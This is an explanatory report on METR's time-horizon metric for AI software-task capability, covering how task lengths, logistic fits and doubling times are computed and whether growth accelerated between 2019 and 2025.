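# How fast AI time horizons on software tasks grew from 2019 to 2025, and whether the growth sped up

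## What a time horizon is and how its growth rate is calculated

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Since March 2025, it has summarized its results for each AI model as one number, the model's time horizon. This is the length of software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a time horizon of 2 seconds, while its o3, released in April 2025, has one of 110 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues, introduced the method and reports both figures.

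AI models' time horizons fall close to a straight line when plotted against release date on a logarithmic scale, which means they grew exponentially. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Later fits to recent models alone give three to four months. Telling whether AI progress on software really sped up, or only the measurement changed, requires knowing how METR calculates a doubling time from passes and fails. METR first calculates each model's time horizon, then fits a line through those time horizons, so any errors in the first step carry over into the second.

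### Where the tasks come from

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, a suite that METR now calls TH1. Of these, 97 belong to HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. HCAST tasks take a person from one minute to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data files from one format to another, then write a Python script that does it. One of the 8-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

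RE-Bench adds seven open-ended machine learning research problems, each with a nominal length of eight hours. One is to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does.

The other 66 tasks, which METR wrote and named SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), are single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. METR needed tasks this short to measure the oldest AI models. GPT-2 can't run in the software METR uses for longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues assigned it a zero on all of HCAST and RE-Bench, where the far more capable GPT-3 actually scored zero. To avoid biasing the results, METR wrote the SWAA tasks before seeing any AI attempts. It later dropped five of the 71 drafts because more than one human had failed them.

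Most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take about four minutes or more, so time horizons between those ranges are hard to estimate precisely. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, falls in this gap, with a time horizon of about 30 seconds (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

Every task comes with an automatic scoring program. METR (2026) has since moved to a suite of 228 tasks, TH1.1, drawn from the same three sources.

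### How long a task takes

METR bases the length of a task on how long people take to do it. It hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks in the same computing environment that the AI gets. It recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. METR calls each timed attempt a human baseline. TH1 uses more than 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours in all.

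The length of an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the root of their product, so one hour and four hours average to two hours instead of two and a half. Kwa and colleagues prefer it to the ordinary average because human times for the same task are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and because it better predicts which tasks the AI will pass. For SWAA, METR's own staff did the timing with a web app that stops the clock at the click, since the usual set-up adds seconds of overhead to a task that may last only two. RE-Bench instead gave everyone eight hours, and the average score of those who used seven to nine became the pass mark.

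Task lengths are based only on successful human attempts, which were 286 of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues argue that many of the failures provide little information about the tasks, because people lacked the right expertise or gave up early when the pay scheme rewarded moving on to something easier. But if half the people fail a long task, those who finish it are probably the faster ones, so the task's estimated length is too short. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they may be underestimating the AI models as a result. They also calculated a time horizon for the humans, as they did for the AI models. For people who had up to eight hours per task, it was about an hour and a half, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low.

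The people METR hires have never seen the project, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. When Kwa and colleagues gave some real issues from one of METR's code repositories to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Adding simple comments to ten files, for example, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. METR therefore advises readers of its current measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

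For 21 of the HCAST tasks in TH1, the researchers had no usable human time, so they estimated the length from similar tasks or from quality-check runs under looser conditions. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the strongest AI models. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than anything in the original suite.

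In March 2026, METR analyzed tasks whose lengths researchers had guessed before people were timed doing them. About 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four of METR's best determination of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours based on a guess could be a two-hour task. A single timed attempt was slightly more accurate, with 80% within a factor of three. Errors partly cancel when a task has several timed attempts, but not when it has only a single guess. Four attempts reduce the factor to about 1.7, based on METR's noise figures.

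In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its authors' peers. This is a fair criticism of the level of the time horizons, but it matters less for their growth rate. If METR had hired people who were half as fast, every task length and every time horizon would double, and the slope of the line would not change. The slope would be affected only if the error differed between short and long tasks.

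Kwa and colleagues also tried their method on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software fixes for which annotators had estimated the lengths. Four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's people 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two fixes estimated at one to four hours took two to three hours, in line with the estimate. So the estimates were too short for the easy tasks but not for the hard ones. This lowers the time horizons of weak, older AI models without affecting those of strong ones, which makes the trend look steeper than it is.

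### From passes and fails to a time horizon

Each AI model attempts each task about eight times (six in METR's more recent evaluations). It works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and feeds the output back to it. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. On tasks with graded scores, an attempt passes if it meets a human standard.

METR then fits an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to the results of one AI model at a time. METR writes it as

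p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance that the AI model completes a task and t is the length of that task. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, or time horizon for short. The slope β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

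In terms of the odds of success, the formula is p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. Doubling the length of the task halves the odds when β = 1 and reduces them less when β is smaller.

METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, the task length at which the AI model should succeed four times in five. Four successes to one failure means odds of 4, so (h/t)^β = 4, and solving for t gives

80% time horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β).

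Take an AI model with h = 60 minutes. If β = 1, its 80% time horizon is a quarter of that, 15 minutes. If β = 0.6, the exponent becomes 1.67, the time horizon shrinks by a factor of ten, and about 6 minutes are left. Here are the two curves at a few task lengths:

| Task length | Chance of success, β = 1 | Chance of success, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 91% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 70% |
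| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 10 hours | 9% | 20% |

Both AI models would have the same time horizon on METR's main chart, though one is more reliable on short tasks and the other sometimes completes a very long one. Both slopes are plausible. Kwa and colleagues found 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. In March 2026, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February, showed a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of just over one hour, which implies a β close to 0.6.

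Curves of this kind come from educational testing, where statisticians estimate how hard a question is from test-takers' answers. METR bases difficulty on human working time instead. This gives results in minutes and hours, and testing a new AI model never changes the scores of old ones, but human time is only a rough guide to what an AI model finds hard. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Succeeding "half the time" therefore depends partly on chance within a task and partly on which tasks are in the suite.

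The chart is easy to misread, as MIT Technology Review pointed out in an article summarised by Newsroom America. The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. The most common mistake is to think that a two-hour time horizon means the AI can work alone for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doing many short tasks in a row also doesn't produce a long time horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

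An AI with an eight-hour time horizon is also far from able to do a day's work in an ordinary job. The tasks used to measure it are mostly software, machine learning and security problems with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Weights and confidence intervals

Many tasks are very similar to each other. In one HCAST family, for example, the AI has to construct crosswords of different sizes. A model that can do one can usually do the others, so counting each task fully would give crosswords too much influence on the result. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. Sixteen crossword tasks would each have a weight of 1/4, so together they would count as much as four unrelated tasks.

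The weights enter the fit directly. For each AI model, METR looks for the h and β that maximise the sum, over all tasks, of w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)), where w is the weight of the task, S the share of attempts that the AI model passed, and p the chance that the curve assigns. (Until March 2026 a penalty on large values of β was in there too, by mistake.)

METR uses resampling to estimate how much the result depends on the particular tasks in the suite. It draws task families at random, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, then refits the curve to the resampled data. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and used the range covering the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

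This interval captures how much the number might have changed if METR had used a different set of tasks of the same general kind. METR acknowledges that its intervals don't account for errors in the task lengths.

The intervals can be very wide. Lee points out that the one for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To measure an AI model properly, METR needs both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. No task in TH1.1 is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

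### From time horizons to a doubling time

For the trend METR uses only frontier models, those with the longest time horizon of any measured model at their release. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons:

log h = a + b × (release date in days).

The slope b is the growth rate per day. The time horizon doubles when its natural logarithm rises by 0.693, so the doubling time D is 0.693/b days, and the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) per year. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or growth of about a third of a percent per day and a factor of 3.4 per year. The confidence interval from the same resampling is 166 to 240 days, which corresponds to a factor of 2.9 to 4.6 per year.

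When METR fitted only models released since 2024, on TH1.1, the doubling time was 89 days. At that rate, time horizons grow 17-fold in one year and nearly 300-fold in two, compared with 3.4-fold and about 12-fold when the doubling time is about seven months.

Forecasts depend far more on the growth rate of the time horizon than on its current length. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If time horizons double every 218 days, or grow by a factor of 3.2 each year, reaching tasks of one working month (167 hours) takes eight more doublings, or about 4.8 years. If o1's true time horizon were only half as long, it would take one more doubling, which adds 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

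Errors in the time horizons can make the estimated slope wrong, but many of these errors affect all the models in the same way. For example, tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to pick easy ones, all the models' measured time horizons would be longer, which would shift the line up without changing its slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than the time horizon of any single model.

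But this protection is limited, because the long tasks hardly affect the time horizon of GPT-4, which fails them anyway, while the time horizons of the newest AI models depend heavily on them. An error in the long tasks therefore raises or lowers the recent end of the trend line, and this distorts the growth rate more when the line covers a shorter period. Suppose the true doubling time is 207 days, and we draw the line through just two AI models released a year apart. If the later model's time horizon is too high by a factor of two, the doubling time would appear to be 132 days. If the two models were released six years apart, the same error would reduce it only to 189 days.

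The line can also mislead even if every time horizon on it is correct. Its slope depends on which AI models are included and which year it starts, and a straight line assumes a single growth rate throughout. If growth did speed up in 2024, a line starting in 2019 would give a rate too high for the earlier years and too low for the later ones. Starting the line in 2024 avoids that problem but leaves few data points. Kwa and colleagues had seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and said they had low confidence in a trend based on those alone.

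## March 2025: the first trend line, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

METR's first trend line, published in March 2025, runs from GPT-2 in February 2019 to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet six years later. Over that period, the time horizon rose from two seconds to 59 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. This is equivalent to growth of about 3.3-fold per year, with a range of 2.8-fold to 4.4-fold across the interval.

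Kwa and colleagues later revised the paper, adding OpenAI's o3 and putting "Software" in the title. The 207-day doubling time comes from this revision. Both versions suggest that growth may have been faster from 2024 on, but the figure supporting this changed a lot between them.

### The models and their time horizons

The original paper covers 13 models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Here are 11 of them, with their average success rates on the one-step SWAA tasks and on the longer HCAST tasks:

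| Model | Released | Time horizon | Success on SWAA | Success on HCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | 40% | 0% (assigned) |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | seconds | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes | 98% | 23% |
| GPT-4 (updated) | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes | 97% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.4 minutes | 98% | 25% |
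| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | 98% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes | 100% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 29 minutes | 99% | 46% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 100% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 100% | 58% |

The five-minute figure for the first GPT-4 comes from *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a Second Thoughts newsletter article about the paper, and is a reading of METR's chart. The figure for GPT-3.5 is Lee's. GPT-3 could do some tasks that need only a few words of writing, but it failed every task longer than a minute.

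The time horizon less than doubled between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, then rose more than sixfold over the next nine months.

To find out what had improved, Kwa and colleagues looked at 31 failed attempts by the November 2023 GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its failures GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in two. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 cases, compared with eight for GPT-4. This could be because o1 succeeds on the easier tasks, so the ones it fails are harder.

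### Three models for the first four years

Only three models date from 2019 to 2022, and none from 2021. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues instead tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertises as performing equivalently. They plotted these replacements at the originals' release dates. They report that leaving out the zeros they assigned to GPT-2 makes almost no difference.

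A bigger problem is that the two ends of the line come from different tests, connected only by how long the tasks take humans. The table shows that GPT-2 and GPT-3 have no successes on HCAST, so their time horizons depend entirely on SWAA. All the models from GPT-4 onwards pass at least 97% of SWAA, so their time horizons depend almost entirely on HCAST and RE-Bench. GPT-3.5, the only model in between, passes nearly all of SWAA and nearly none of HCAST.

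A ten-second multiple-choice question from SWAA may not be on the same scale as a ten-minute programming task from HCAST. Kwa and colleagues note that success rates drop suddenly at the boundary between the two task sets, where a smooth curve would predict a gradual decline. HCAST tasks may be harder for AI than their length suggests. If so, the newer models' time horizons are underestimated relative to those of the older models, and the long trend line is too flat.

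Guessing would also flatten the trend line. Some SWAA tasks are multiple choice, with a 25% chance of guessing right, and METR's curve doesn't account for this. Kwa and colleagues say that this affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3 and doesn't meaningfully change the results. Still, it makes these two oldest models look better than they were. Replacement models would have the same effect if they are stronger than the originals. Correcting for either problem would make early growth faster and closer to the recent rate.

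Over six years, though, no plausible error in GPT-2's score would cut the doubling time from about seven months to three. A line drawn directly from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a doubling time of 204 days. If GPT-2's true time horizon was one second instead of two, the doubling time would be 187 days, and if it was four seconds, 225 days.

### How well an exponential fits

A straight line on the logarithmic chart fits the data very well. Its R², the share of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon that the line accounts for, is at least 0.96 in every variant Kwa and colleagues tried. They also tried linear growth, in which the time horizon gains the same number of minutes each year, and hyperbolic growth, which is slow for a long time and then rises to infinity at a fixed date. Both fit poorly.

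GPT-4's time horizon fits an exponential curve better than a straight line or a simple hyperbola. Suppose we draw each curve through only GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then use it to predict GPT-4's time horizon in March 2023. The straight line predicts about 40 minutes. The simplest hyperbola, with the time horizon equal to k/(T − date), predicts six seconds and reaches infinity about a day after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. The exponential predicts 5.2 minutes, close to the measured value of about five minutes.

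But a high R² is weak evidence that the growth rate stayed the same. The time horizon doubled almost 11 times in this period, and nearly any series that rises steadily over that range will look straight on a log scale. For example, if a series with one model per year doubled every eight months for five years and every four months in the sixth, a straight line fitted to the logarithms would still have an R² of 0.98, even though the growth rate had doubled.

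Kwa and colleagues did consider a curve whose growth rate rises over time, the double exponential:

log h = a + b·exp(c × (date + d)).

When c is small, this is nearly the same as an ordinary exponential, so it can always fit at least as well. They rejected it because, with only 12 frontier models, the extra parameters would more likely fit noise than improve predictions. They also note that a curve that eventually levels off looks just like an exponential early on. They chose the exponential as the simplest curve that works, and the comparison doesn't rule out a speed-up. Formal tests for a speed-up came only in 2026.

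They argue that growth must become faster than exponential at some point if anyone builds an AI that can do everything human experts can. Such a system would complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches.

### How much the method matters

Kwa and colleagues tested how their choices affected the date when the trend is forecast to reach a time horizon of one working month. For each source of error, they altered the data at random 10,000 times and recalculated the date. They resampled the tasks, the attempts and the models. They turned the weighting of similar tasks on and off, and varied the strength of the penalty on β that METR removed in 2026. They also multiplied each task length by a random factor based on how much human times vary.

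None of this moved the date far. In the revised paper, the central estimate is mid-2029 and the 80% interval is about two years wide. The trend also held up when Kwa and colleagues dropped RE-Bench, used only the best or only the worst human time for each task, or replaced release dates with estimated training dates.

Scoring made more of a difference. With partial credit instead of pass or fail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of nearly two hours instead of one. Kwa and colleagues think this overstates recent models' time horizons, because an average score of 0.5 is usually easier to get than a human-level result half the time. It probably overstates the slope of the trend too, because graded scores are more common on the longer tasks.

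METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a blog post announcing the paper of the same name, says that the results don't seem especially sensitive to which tasks or models are included. A tenfold error in all the time horizons would change the forecast by only about two years. However, fitting the trend to the 2024 and 2025 models alone moves the forecast date for month-long tasks about 2.5 years earlier, so the choice of starting year affects the forecast more than a tenfold error would. Resampling the models doesn't reveal this, because a random sample from the whole list nearly always includes some old ones.

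### The first suggestion of faster growth

METR saw signs that growth might have sped up before it built the long trend line. In exploratory work, it measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench only, and found that the time horizon doubled about every six months, or about every three months using just the 2024 models. But only two of the models were from 2023, and the results changed too much with the choice of years to support a forecast. METR therefore created the SWAA tasks, which let it extend the line back to GPT-2.

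For models from 2023 to 2025, without the SWAA tasks, the original paper gives a doubling time of 191 days, only 11% faster growth than over the full six years. When Kwa and colleagues extended this shorter trend line back, it predicted the older models' time horizons well. But the 2024 models alone, on all three sets of tasks, still gave a doubling time of 104 days.

Kwa and colleagues noted in the original paper that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lie above the long-run line. This could mean that growth sped up from 2024, but they found the gap hard to distinguish from noise and proposed a formal test for a change in slope as future work. In its blog post, METR gave an overall range of one to four doublings per year, which includes both the 212-day trend (1.7 doublings per year) and the 104-day trend (3.5).

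The 104-day doubling time also depends heavily on starting in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a measured time horizon of nine minutes, less than half the 22 minutes that the line from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives for its release date. From GPT-4o to o1, the time horizon doubled every 98 days. Starting instead from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which has nearly the same time horizon but came out six months earlier, gives 180 days. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 was therefore catching up after a slow year. Catching up can't fully explain the growth if later models keep rising above the line, but in March 2025 only o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done so.

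A real change was at least plausible, because AI companies had begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions by rewarding them when the final result was right. Kwa and colleagues thought this training could speed up growth for years, or give a one-time boost that would end when the easy gains ran out. They considered a lasting speed-up more likely.

### Checks on other measures and other tasks

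If the time horizon is a sensible measure, its growth rate shouldn't depend on the 50% threshold. The original paper gives a doubling time of 213 days for the 80% time horizon, almost identical to the 212 days for the 50% one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% time horizon. A factor of four is two doublings, so, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), AI should go from succeeding at a task half the time to succeeding 80% of the time in about 14 months. The similar doubling times support the estimated growth rate, but they come from the same models and tasks, so any error in the task lengths would affect both.

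SWE-bench Verified is a more independent check, since other people made the tasks and estimated their lengths. Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons for six models on it:

| Model | Time horizon, METR's tasks | Time horizon, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
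| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

The time horizon also grows exponentially on SWE-bench Verified, doubling about every 70 days. This is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it appears, because between the November 2023 GPT-4 and o1, the time horizon grew 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified but less than fivefold on METR's own tasks. Since both figures compare the same two models, the difference must come from the tasks and their estimated lengths.

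METR suspects the estimated task lengths, which were too short for the easy fixes but not for the hard ones. The annotators assumed an engineer with a few hours of experience with the code, whereas METR's contractors had to learn it first, which lengthens a short task proportionally more than a long one. For fixes in the shortest category, METR used a length of 3.9 minutes, but its contractors took 33 minutes on average.

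So the shortest fixes take about eight times as long as estimated, which is close to the factor by which SWE-bench Verified understates the time horizons of the two weakest models. As a rough correction, multiplying GPT-4's time horizon by eight and leaving o1's unchanged raises the doubling time between them from 73 days to about 160. Four fixes are too few for a precise correction, but the 70-day figure is poor evidence of a speed-up.

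METR's test on its own code gives evidence about the level of the time horizons but not about their growth. Kwa and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 six tasks drawn from five real issues in one of METR's repositories, with one issue split in two. The staff who maintained the code graded the solutions from 0 to 1, as they would a colleague's work. All three models scored zero or almost zero on four of the tasks. On the other two, o1 averaged 0.875 and 0.85.

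One of the tasks with almost no successes was adding comments to ten files, which took the maintainer five minutes and the contractor 93. A model with a time horizon of 39 minutes should easily do a five-minute task, but not a 93-minute one. Kwa and colleagues conclude that contractor times predict AI performance better. The three models were released within a few months of each other, so their results can't show whether progress on such work is faster or slower.

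Real work is also less tidy than METR's tasks, and AI models might be improving more slowly at the untidy parts. To check this, METR rated each HCAST and RE-Bench task on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a single mistake can ruin the result or whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Each factor that applies to a task lowers the success rate by about eight percentage points compared to what the task's length would predict. A time horizon measured on messier tasks would therefore be shorter.

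The growth does not seem to depend on how messy the tasks are. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from 2023 to 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This is evidence against the worry that AI is getting better only at tidy tasks, but it covers a narrow range of messiness. The tasks' average messiness score is 3.2 out of 16 and none scores above eight, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

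Second Thoughts makes the same objection and adds that even these scores may understate the gap, since the tasks involve little or no collaboration or negotiation. The article suggests that AI might improve at different rates on different kinds of work, just as wind turbines get cheaper more slowly than solar panels as production grows. METR's data can't show whether this is true, because no task in the suite is messy enough.

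Changes that make a task messier for people can make it easier for AI. Kwa and colleagues modified a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents. They replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and removed the name of the report containing the answer from the instructions. People now took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report's name exactly as the instructions gave it, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. By METR's measure, the new task is more than twice as long, yet it was easier for o1. One such task has little effect on a trend, but many of them could distort it if they were concentrated among the long tasks.

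### What changed in the revised paper

The revised paper, which Kwa and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, adds o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The main estimates compare as follows:

| | Original paper | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon | 59 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 110 minutes (o3) |
| Doubling time, 2019–2025 | 212 days (171–249) | 207 days (166–240) |
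| Doubling time of the 80% time horizon | 213 days | 204 days |
| Doubling time, 2023–2025, without SWAA | 191 days | 172 days |
| Doubling time, 2024 models only | 104 days | 143 days |

Adding a model whose time horizon was nearly twice the previous record shortened the long-run doubling time by only five days. The long-run trend line is therefore a stable summary of the six years, but it would barely change at first if growth sped up.

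o3 itself is the best evidence for a speed-up in either version. It lies above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the old trend still held. Kwa and colleagues also found the gap when they used partial credit, and said that it may imply a faster trend in 2024 and early 2025. Much of o3's lead comes from RE-Bench, where it reached the human standard in 40% of attempts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%. On HCAST the two are much closer, at 65% and 58%. RE-Bench has only seven tasks, all in machine learning research, so an unusually good result there says less about software work in general.

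Without SWAA, growth from 2023 to 2025 is about 20% faster than the six-year trend, compared with 11% when SWAA is included. Kwa and colleagues still consider this difference within the margin of error.

The doubling time estimated from 2024 models moved in the opposite direction, rising from 104 days to 143. Adding o3 can't be the reason, because OpenAI released it in 2025. The revision changed the six-year estimate by only 2% but the one-year estimate by 38%, without any new models from that year. Time horizons grow more than 11-fold per year if they double every 104 days, and less than sixfold if they double every 143. Both rates are faster than the long-run trend, but with so few models, the size of the speed-up depended on details of the analysis that hardly affected the longer trend line.

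## April 2025 to January 2026: new models above the line, and the first objections

METR published a time horizon of about an hour and a half for o3 in April 2025, on the day OpenAI released the model. This was well above the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then less than two months old. By December, METR had tested several stronger models on the same 170 tasks, and every model that set a new record was above the original trend line.

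The final TH1 results, in minutes, come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last two columns show what a constant growth rate since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would predict:

| Model | Released | Time horizon (confidence interval) | Predicted, doubling every 212 days | Predicted, doubling every 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 66 | 75 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 (48–235) | 87 | 121 |
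| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 96 | 142 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | 135 | 257 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 137 | 264 |

Some of these values differ from those METR published elsewhere. METR first announced 162 minutes for Codex-Max, and the revised paper lists o3 at 110 minutes instead of 94. Both differences are small compared to the confidence intervals.

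### Seven months or four

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of 56 minutes in the same list. If the time horizon doubles every D days, the predicted time horizon after n days is 56 × 2^(n/D) minutes. GPT-5 came out 164 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the original doubling time of 212 days predicts about 96 minutes, while a doubling time of 122 days, or four months, predicts 142 minutes. GPT-5's measured time horizon was 138 minutes, close to the faster prediction. Opus 4.5, released 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon slightly above the faster prediction and more than twice the slower one.

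But Codex-Max, which OpenAI released five days before Opus 4.5, was closer to the slower prediction. A line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a doubling time of 165 days if it ends at Codex-Max and 115 days if it ends at Opus 4.5.

Both predictions also fall inside the confidence interval of every model in the table, so no single measurement rules out the seven-month trend. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, points out in a note on its limitations, published by METR in January 2026, that the models share much of their error, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest. He adds that he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true time horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, those values imply doubling times of 143 and 98 days, both well below the seven-month trend's 212 days.

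Starting from one model is a simplification, since METR fits its trend line through many models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above the original line, so that line predicts even shorter time horizons than the 96 minutes for GPT-5 and 137 minutes for Opus 4.5 predicted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone. But those predictions depend on the 56-minute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a confidence interval of 28 to 94 minutes. If its true time horizon was 80 minutes, doubling every 212 days would predict 137 minutes for GPT-5, almost exactly what METR measured, and 195 minutes for Opus 4.5, still well short of the measured 289.

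METR's own fits to all the TH1 results show the same pattern. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 is 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223, so the new models shortened the original estimate only slightly. The doubling time is 165 days for models released since 2023 and 109 days for those released since 2024. When METR moved to TH1.1 in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon rose to 214 minutes and Opus 4.5's to 320, which made the recent trend even steeper.

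### What METR made of it at the time

METR's researchers treated a faster trend as a serious possibility from the spring of 2025, but they kept the seven-month estimate. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* noted that the time horizon had doubled every 3.5 months over the previous year. At that pace, in another 12 months it would reach 16 hours, which is too long for HCAST to measure. In July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave the doubling time as seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024".

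METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), which covers that evaluation, METR wrote that AI capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend". In November, METR reported that Codex-Max fell between the seven-month and four-month trends and was consistent with both, and called the result an on-trend improvement over GPT-5.

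METR used the growth rate in that evaluation to estimate an upper limit on what OpenAI might build in the following six months. It resampled its data to get a range of growth rates for OpenAI's models, and allowed for OpenAI having an equally capable model in-house 60 days before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR considered too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power could break the trend.

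The result for Opus 4.5 was harder to interpret. On 19 December, METR announced a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. In the announcement, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR said that its suite had too few long tasks to set a reliable upper limit and that it would be surprised if the true value were over 20 hours.

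The 80% time horizon shows no such jump. It was 26 minutes for GPT-5, 32 for Codex-Max and 27 for Opus 4.5. If it had doubled every 212 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's roughly 15 minutes, it would have been 26 minutes for GPT-5 and 37 for Opus 4.5. Doubling every 122 days would have given 38 and 71. By this measure, GPT-5 was on the slower trend and Opus 4.5 was below it.

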